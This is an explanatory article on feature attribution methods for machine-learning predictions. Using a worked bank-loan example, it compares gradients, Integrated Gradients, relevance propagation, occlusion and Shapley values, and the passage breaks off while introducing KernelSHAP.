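# Comparing gradient, perturbation, information-theoretic and causal explanations of model predictions

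## What does it mean for a feature to drive a prediction?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each feature a number for how much it contributed. A model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn a description of something, such as a loan applicant, a photograph or a paragraph, into a prediction. Features are the pieces of that description, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the tokens (words and fragments of words) of a text. A refused loan applicant might want these numbers, as might a radiologist checking a computer's cancer diagnosis or a biologist looking for the genes that determine whether a drug works. But "contributed" has several meanings, and Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* that each method that ranks features defines importance differently.

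A model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number, f(x). For a classifier, f(x) is the score for one of the classes. An attribution is a list of d scores, one for each feature. The surveys *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) and *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) both start from this definition.

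Take an invented bank that scores its applicants like this:

f = 500 + 3 × income − 4 × debt + 40 × account

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and "account" is 1 for people with a savings account and 0 for everyone else. The bank lends to anyone with 530 points or more. Ana earns 40 thousand, owes 30 thousand and has no savings account, so she scores 500 and the bank refuses her. Real credit models are more complicated, but even in this one, which can be worked out by hand, the question "which feature mattered?" is ambiguous.

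### Four questions about one refusal

Ana could start by asking how her score would respond to a nudge. The tool for this is the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves a tiny amount and the others stay put:

∂f/∂xᵢ = the limit, as h shrinks to 0, of (f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x)) / h

The derivative is 3 points per thousand dollars for income and −4 for debt, so by this standard debt matters more. The comparison depends on the units, since income measured in single dollars would have a derivative of 0.003. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes from Ana's current values. If the bank stopped adding points for income above 35 thousand dollars, her derivative for income would be zero, even though her income up to that level had earned her 105 points. Having a savings account can't change by a small amount, because a person either has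 one or doesn't.

We can also ask what the score would have been if the bank had not known Ana's income. The formula still needs a value for income, so whoever asks has to pick one. The reference input that supplies it is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: all zeros, the average input, an example drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph. The choice can determine whether income counts as having helped or hurt Ana's score. With a baseline of zero income, her score drops from 500 to 380, so income contributed +120 points. With the average applicant's income of 50 thousand as the baseline, her score rises to 530, so income contributed −30.

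Many methods replace the single baseline with an average over possible values. An expectation is such an average, with each value weighted by its probability: E[f(X)] = Σ f(x) P(x). A conditional expectation takes the average only over cases that match what is already known, and the notation is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where S is the set of known features. Suppose that people with Ana's debt and no savings account earn 60 thousand on average, because lenders extend more credit to high earners. Then someone who knew everything about Ana except her income would expect a score of 560, and her actual income cost her 60 points instead of 30. (A rule that assigns an expected output to every set of known features is a value function, and Shapley values are one way to turn it into scores.)

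Filling in a value without regard to the other features can produce an unrealistic input, such as an applicant with an income of 12 thousand and a mortgage of 900 thousand. An altered input unlike anything in the training data is called an off-distribution input, and the model's output for it may mean very little. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that this is a problem in images, too, because blanking out pixels can create sharp artificial patterns, to which a model may respond arbitrarily.

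The third question concerns information: how much does knowing a feature reduce uncertainty? The standard measure of uncertainty comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and its name is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, which gives an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a person who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable lowers the entropy of another, on average:

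I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

A truthful report of how a fair coin landed carries 1 bit about that coin and 0 bits about some other coin. Shannon proved that this quantity, called mutual information, is never negative.

Suppose that half of the loan applicants with Ana's income and debt have a steady job, which the bank does not record. Of those with a steady job, 90% repay and 80% have a savings account. Of the others, 50% repay and 20% have an account. Having an account does not itself affect repayment. These assumptions imply that 82% of account holders repay, compared with 58% of people without an account and 70% of the whole group. The uncertainty about repayment is 0.88 bits when account status is unknown and averages 0.83 bits when it is known, so the account provides about 0.05 bits of information about repayment.

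That number depends on what else is known. If the bank did record jobs, the account would add nothing, since within each job group holders and non-holders repay equally often. A feature that is useless alone can also become informative once others are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) concludes that a single importance score can reveal at most one of these kinds of association.

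The 0.05 bits also describe the group, whereas the derivatives and the missing-income figures were about Ana. An attribution is local if it explains one prediction and global if it describes behaviour over a whole dataset. Local and global attributions can look quite different. For example, a feature that raises the prediction for half of the applicants and lowers it by the same amount for the other half matters for every applicant, yet its average contribution is zero.

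Finally, Ana may ask what would happen if she opened an account. She can't tell from the figures of 82% and 58%, because they come from observing people who already had accounts or didn't. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains the difference with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are more common in hot weather. Days with low ice cream sales have less crime because they tend to be colder, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the weather, so it would not reduce crime. In the book's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x for everybody.

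When a third variable Z, such as weather or a steady job, is the only thing that influences both X and Y, the second quantity follows from an adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

This gives a repayment rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with a savings account, and also 0.70 without one. The 24-point gap in repayment disappears when accounts are assigned rather than just observed. The calculation needs job data, which the bank never collected, and the assumption that jobs influence accounts and repayment in the way described, which cannot be derived from the bank's table.

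### The score and the repayment

If Ana opens the account, her score goes to 540 and she gets the loan, but her chance of repaying stays at 58%. Whether the account matters depends on whether we are explaining the model's output or the real outcome it predicts.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a bank loan to make the same criticism of explanation methods in general. Such a method might recommend that an applicant increase their salary. People usually assume that this would change the real risk of default as well as the bank's estimate of it, but the method does not guarantee that. Haufe and colleagues consider such advice relevant only for changing the model's output, and call it irresponsible to apply it to the outcome itself.

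Researchers add to the confusion by using the word "intervention" for two different acts. The first is changing the model's input. Anyone with access to the bank's software can do this by typing a 1 into the account box and running the model again, without knowing how the world works. The second is changing something in the world, as when Ana opens the account. Learning how that affects repayment requires an experiment or causal assumptions like those above.

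There are several ways a feature can matter to the model without affecting the outcome. It can stand in for a cause, as the savings account does for a steady job. It can also be a consequence of the outcome. If the bank's records include calls from a debt collector, those calls predict default extremely well, but blocking them would not prevent it. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) built small artificial datasets with known causes, one of which had a feature of this second type. A standard attribution method rated that feature important, although its true causal effect was zero.

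A suppressor variable is a feature that has no relation to the outcome by itself but helps the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example, which can be adapted to banking. Suppose repayment depends on how much money a person has just after payday. The bank sees only how much the person has spent since payday and their balance on the day of the application, which is the payday amount minus that spending. Suppose also that spending is unrelated to the payday amount, so by itself it doesn't help predict repayment. A good model will still use it, because adding the spending to the balance, with equal weight on each, recovers the payday amount exactly.

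Is the model "using" the spending? If the applicant spends another hundred dollars, the balance falls by a hundred, so the sum and the score stay the same. If a clerk instead enters a higher spending figure without changing the balance, the score goes up. Someone who sees only the weights might conclude that heavy spenders are better borrowers.

A feature can also matter to the outcome but hardly at all to the model. Job training, for example, may raise a person's income and so their chance of repaying, but if the model already has income as an input, adding job training doesn't improve its prediction. Flaxman and colleagues included this pattern too, and the attribution method gave the upstream cause a low score although changing it would have had a large effect on the outcome. Gevaert and colleagues observe that a model may also make no use of a perfectly informative feature because another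 feature carries the same information.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether an attribution should describe the model or the data depends on its purpose, and they tested one case of each. In both cases they compared two versions of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. One version fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, and the other fills them in with values that fit the known ones. The first case used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. The researchers trained a simple model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the first version's rankings.

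This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the first version gives each feature a score equal to its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures. That quantity is still the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's score.

In the second case they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that deliberately ignores most features and compared how many of the 40 genes each version found. This time the second version found more, because the model had kept only some genes from each correlated group and the second version shared the credit with the rest. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment would want that, but the result is still only a list of candidates, because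 sharing credit among correlated genes doesn't show which of them affect the response.

Chen and colleagues think that most people who ask for an explanation want to understand the model itself, so attributions should usually be true to the model. Haufe and colleagues disagree, arguing that explaining the model's function alone is not enough for checking a model, for scientific discovery or for finding out what to change. The first view seems right for Ana, who wants to pass the threshold. The second seems right for a debt adviser who wants her not to default, because explaining the score, however carefully, won't make up for missing knowledge about repayment.

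### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of her low income, and both she and the clerk find this believable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If the bank's software had relied mostly on Ana's postcode, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination in high-stakes settings. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation that comes with it.

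They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor, they argue, can faithfulness be tested by checking whether people make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though the highlights did not show how the model made its predictions.

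A faithful explanation can still mislead anyone who takes it for a statement about the world. The bank's formula does award 40 points for a savings account. Common tests of faithfulness remove a feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Haufe and colleagues show that removing a suppressor also makes them worse, so a method that ranks the suppressor highly will pass. That seems fair as a judgment about the model, but it doesn't answer the question about repayment.

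Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be perfectly faithful. An explanation is shorter than the model it describes, so it loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two disagree. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Their definition and this graded view are both still in use, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). In the example of the invented bank, three numbers and a baseline reconstruct Ana's score exactly. If each thousand of debt lowered the score more for poor applicants than for rich ones, three numbers could still add up to her score, but they would not show how her income changed the way her debt affected it.

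## What does a gradient say about a feature?

The bank's formula adds 3 points per thousand dollars of income for every applicant, so one set of derivatives describes it completely. A neural network's derivatives change with the input. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by learned weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total, z. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(z, 0), so positive totals stay the same and negative ones become zero.

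The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at one input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers, and they began with the linear case. If the score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image x₀ the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

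f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀

The saliency map shows |wᵢ| for each pixel, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. It takes little computation because backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from output back to input, produces every derivative in a single pass.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the pixels with large gradients lay on the object by using their gradient maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had learned from image labels alone. It failed on 46.4% of the test images when allowed five guesses, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. The maps therefore locate the object roughly, but the test checks where the gradients are large, not how much each pixel added to the score.

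A slope becomes a contribution when we multiply it by a distance. Expanding f around the actual input x and evaluating the expansion at the all-zeros input gives

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

and each term of the sum is a score called gradient times input. For Ana, income gets 3 × 40 = 120, debt gets −4 × 30 = −120, and the savings account she doesn't have gets 0. The total is 0, which is correct, since an applicant with zeros everywhere also scores 500. The units no longer matter either: with income in single dollars the calculation is 0.003 × 40,000, which is still 120. The signs survive, too. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether a feature counts for or against a class.

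Both methods need a model with informative derivatives, and access to them. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps and its slope is zero everywhere else, so its gradient is useless. A model can't be differentiated with respect to words, so for text these methods use the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Gradient times input also assumes that the slope at x describes the function reasonably well all the way from x to zero.

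### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

That last assumption can fail with a single feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0. The output has increased from 0 to 1, and because x is the only feature, it must account for the whole increase. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so gradient and gradient times input are both 0. This problem is called saturation, and Ana would have it too if the bank stopped adding points for income above $35,000.

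Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope over the whole journey from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

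The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. The proof takes two lines. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the journey. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores on the right.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points. With m = 1 the only point is x itself, so with a zero baseline the result is again gradient times input, which is 0 in the saturation example. Five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. By completeness, the scores should add up to the difference in output, so if they don't, more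 points are needed.

Completeness can't show that the split among features is right, though. A method that handed the whole difference to the first feature would satisfy it as well. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore asked for more. A feature that the function never uses should get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the weighted sum of their scores. They also asked for implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. Their example is this pair:

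A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks are wired differently but give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. The attributions must match because derivatives depend only on the function.

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only methods that integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to input have all these properties, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Economists already used the straight-line formula to divide costs, and it is related to the Shapley value. The uniqueness claims were too strong. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples and proves four repaired versions,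 each of which uses a different set of properties to single out Integrated Gradients from a class of methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues also found a bug when they applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because the network's architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

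### The baseline and the path

Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how much the baseline matters. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input.

The path matters just as much. If the baseline stays at (0, 0) but x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 1, because the output stays constant while x₂ is 0. If x₂ rises first, the scores swap. Completeness holds on all these paths, so it can't be used to choose between them.

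For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any black pixel in the photograph. A black cat's fur would therefore get zero attribution, however much the classifier relied on it. One remedy is to average the results over many baselines drawn from the training data, which compares the image with typical examples.

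Other researchers have changed the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a blurred image and sharpens it. Several other methods use paths through images that a generative model could have produced, so that the intermediate images resemble real photographs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, trace the speckle in ordinary Integrated Gradients maps to the straight path, which fades in fine texture at the same rate as outlines. They instead use singular value decomposition to write the difference between the image and the baseline as a sum of simple patterns, and their path adds these patterns in order, starting with those that account for most of the difference. Because the path depends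 on the image and not on the network, completeness and implementation invariance still hold.

Kim and colleagues scored each map by adding pixels in order of their attributions, then removing them in the same order, and measuring how the network's confidence changed. On ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.16, the blur variant 0.31 and the spectral variant 0.34. The spectral variant also scored highest with the other two networks on ImageNet, but the blur variant and one other scored higher on flower photographs with ResNet18. The spectral variant took about 16% longer to run than the ordinary method.

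These are large gains over the straight line, but they seem to depend on the big patterns in photographs tending to be the meaningful ones. In a pilot study on text, the new method came close to matching ordinary Integrated Gradients only when its settings made the two paths nearly the same. Kim and colleagues also say that their path is optimal for reconstructing the image, but that this does not guarantee a faithful attribution.

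### Noise and backward rules

SmoothGrad deals with speckle in a different way. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + noiseₙ)

With enough copies, as Sarpong and Commey show, this average is exactly the gradient of another function, the one we get by blurring f over the neighbourhood of x. SmoothGrad is then a plain gradient for a slightly different model. (If the absolute values of the gradients are averaged instead, this equivalence is lost.)

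In the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. With half as much noise, it gives 0.02. The score is no longer zero, but it depends heavily on the noise setting, and completeness doesn't hold.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, takes the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the input. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i adds to the total zⱼ of unit j in the layer above, the basic rule is

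Rᵢ = Σ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, summed over the units j

where R is a unit's share, or "relevance". There are several variants. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. The αβ-rule divides up positive and negative contributions separately, multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by β, and requires α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Researchers still use these rules: *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes recent applications of the γ-rule to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and to a newer architecture, Mamba.

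Sundararajan and colleagues objected that relevance propagation breaks implementation invariance, and networks A and B show how. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1). In network A, the final unit receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. If we divide the output between the features alone, x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. In network B, the final unit receives 2 through x₁ and −1 through x₂, so the scores are 2 and −1.

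However, the objection depends on how the ε-rule treats the bias. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version in which the bias counts towards zⱼ and keeps its own share. In that version, both networks give 3 and −1, the same values as gradient times input. They prove that, leaving aside the small stabilising number, this version is equivalent to gradient times input whenever all the nonlinear functions in a network are ReLUs.

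At each unit, backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the activation function, while the ε-rule in effect multiplies by the ratio of the function's output to its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. So on ReLU networks the ε-rule has the same saturation problem as the gradient, and it gives x a score of 0 in the one-feature example.

For other functions the two numbers can differ greatly. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, has an output of about 0.5 when its input is 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful maps with sigmoids. They also found that DeepLIFT, a related method that uses the ratio of the changes in output and input from a baseline, usually approximated Integrated Gradients well with much less computation, but failed in networks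 whose units multiply each other's outputs.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

Guided backpropagation produces more attractive images than the other methods. It works like ordinary backpropagation, except that at every ReLU it also sets any negative signal coming back from the output to zero. In network A, the signal returning to x₂ is negative, so x₂ gets 0 even though raising it lowers the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this inability to show negative influence a clear drawback.

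In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the right map looks like. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and computed the map again. The network can no longer classify anything, so a map that reflected what it had learned should change. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages from the output down to the input, and also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest alone. They compared the maps before and after using rank correlations and measures of visual similarity.

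The plain gradient changed when the model's weights were randomized, as it should. So did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across an image). Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

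For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking took the signs into account, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input. In a linear model with random weights, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline is the photograph multiplied by random numbers, which gives a noisy copy of the photograph. So the method does respond to the model, but a person looking at the brightness of the map may mostly be seeing the original photograph.

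A second test shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, software that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

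Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why this happens. Consider a small patch y of an image and a large number of filters w with random weights. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that respond positively to the patch, those with w · y > 0. These filters all lean towards y and otherwise point in random directions, so in their average the random parts cancel and what remains is proportional to y:

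average of the surviving w ∝ y / ‖y‖

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so it adds up the surviving filters with positive weights only. This sum rebuilds the patch, and all the patches together rebuild the image, regardless of which class is being explained. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel and leave random noise, which is the correct result for a random network.

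This works with a realistic number of filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours need at most on the order of a thousand copies for an error below 0.1. In a network whose units each took the whole image as input, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 small filters did.

Training only partly changes the picture. The early filters of a trained network respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more of the background. The result looks cleaner but is still much the same for every class. Nie and colleagues showed this by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained network VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

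Some relevance-propagation rules have a similar weakness. Each backward step amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that for many modified rules the product of these matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting point into a multiple of the same pattern. The choice of class can then change the strength of the map but not which pixels stand out. This happened with the αβ-rule at its most common settings, but not with DeepLIFT or the basic rule, which behaves like gradient times input.

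*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the results of the weight test depend on the task and the data. In its experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

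This appears compatible with the theory. The trained filters determine which patches remain after the backward pass, so shapes that the network has learned to ignore can disappear from the picture. Guided backpropagation may therefore show which parts of an image a network responds to and still be a poor guide to why it predicted "panda" over "busby".

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A program that ignored the model and drew new random dots every time would pass. Adebayo and colleagues presented the checks as a way to rule methods out, but people also use them as evidence that a method works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier, finds that its maps change when the weights are random, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on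 the weights.

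## What does changing or removing a feature show?

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input. To learn the effect of a large change, we can make it and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus did this with image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a classifier was really locating the object in a photograph or just using its surroundings, so they covered one part of the photograph after another with a grey square and watched the output. This method is called occlusion, and the score it gives to a patch p is

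f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Occlusion needs no derivatives, so it works on decision trees and on models that people can run but not inspect. It also works when the output has saturated. In the earlier one-feature example, replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x gets a score of 1. The drawback is computing time, since a grid of 20 by 20 patches takes 400 extra runs of the network, while backpropagation takes one backward pass.

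A bigger problem appears when features can substitute for each other. Suppose two banks check only whether an applicant has a savings account and whether they have a guarantor, who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. The OR bank lends to anyone with at least one of these, while the AND bank requires both. Ben has both, so his input is (1, 1), and both banks approve him (output 1). At the baseline (0, 0), both refuse (output 0).

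If we remove Ben's account, the OR bank still approves him because of his guarantor. If we remove only the guarantor, it approves him because of the account. Each feature therefore scores 0, although the bank would refuse him if he had neither. At the AND bank, removing either one makes the bank refuse him, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output differs from the baseline by only 1. If we instead start from the baseline and add only one feature, the scores are (1, 1) for OR and (0, 0) for AND.

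Photographs often contain several features, any one of which is enough for the model's prediction. If a picture shows two dogs, covering either one leaves the other in view, and the score for "dog" may hardly change.

### What takes the place of a missing feature?

The value function v(S) gives an output for every set S of known features, which lets us study combinations of features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods all work by removing features, and that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. They point out that the underlying idea is John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a way of looking for causes by comparing cases with and without the suspected cause.

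There are three main ways to remove a feature. In the formulas, x_S stands for the actual values of the known features, and "rest" for all the others.

- Fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, baseline values for the rest)
- Marginal filling: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the missing values drawn from the data regardless of x_S
- Conditional filling: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], with the missing values drawn only from cases that match x_S

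Suppose half of the AND bank's applicants have both an account and a guarantor, and the other half have neither. We know only that Ben has an account, so we have to fill in his guarantor entry. Filling it with a fixed value of 0 gives an output of 0. Marginal filling takes the entry from a random applicant, so the output averages ½. Conditional filling takes it only from account holders, all of whom have guarantors, so the output is 1.

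| Filling | v(nothing known) | v(account known) | v(both known) | Guarantor's score if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the guarantor's score can be anything from 0 to 1.

Some methods remove features only partly. Blurring is a common way to remove part of an image, but Covert and colleagues note that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring.

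### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join. In an attribution, the features are the participants, and v(S) corresponds to the proceeds of a group S.

At the OR bank, with a baseline of 0, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. At the AND bank, the first adds nothing and the other adds 1. Since each feature comes first in half of the orders, the scores are (½, ½) at both banks. The general formula for d features is

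φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that don't contain i

where |S| is the number of features in S. The expression with the factorials is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, it is ⅓ when S is empty, ⅙ for each of the two sets with one feature, and ⅓ for the set with both of the others.

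Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- The scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features), which is completeness.
- Two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- If we add two value functions together, the scores add up as well.

The proof starts with all-or-nothing games, in which a set of features has value 1 if it contains every member of some team T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never make a difference, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Every value function with v(no features) = 0 is a weighted sum of these games, so the last property determines the scores for all of them. AND is the game with T = {account, guarantor}, so each feature gets ½. OR is the game for {account} plus the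 game for {guarantor} minus the game for both, so each feature gets 1 − ½ = ½.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved a similar result for explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. This class includes DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Within it, only Shapley values add up to the prediction, give missing features a score of zero and satisfy consistency, which means that a feature's score can't go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of other features. Lundberg and Lee named their framework SHAP. Their theorem assumes that the value function has already been chosen, so it doesn't determine how to fill in missing features.

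Ben also can't learn from his Shapley values what would happen if he lost his guarantor. He would keep his loan at the OR bank and lose it at the AND bank, but his Shapley values are the same at both. Subtracting the guarantor's ½ leaves ½, but the real outputs would be 1 at the OR bank and 0 at the AND bank. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary system that recommends 4 units of insulin and credits three test results with 1, 1 and 2 units. A doctor reading these scores would expect a patient without the third result to need 2 units, but the system might well recommend 3. The scores explain the original prediction, and adding up some of them doesn't reliably predict another.

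Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the two banks, so Shapley values are not simply a better version of occlusion. Shapley values divide a total among the features, which is useful for explaining how a score came about. Removing a particular feature is the way to find out what would happen without it.

### Estimating Shapley values by regression

With 20 features, there are already 1,048,576 sets to evaluate. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly. For other models, we can average over a random sample of orders or use KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced.

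KernelSHAP treats each set as a row of switches, with zᵢ = 1 if feature i is known and zᵢ = 0 if it is missing. It then fits a linear model to the outputs:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

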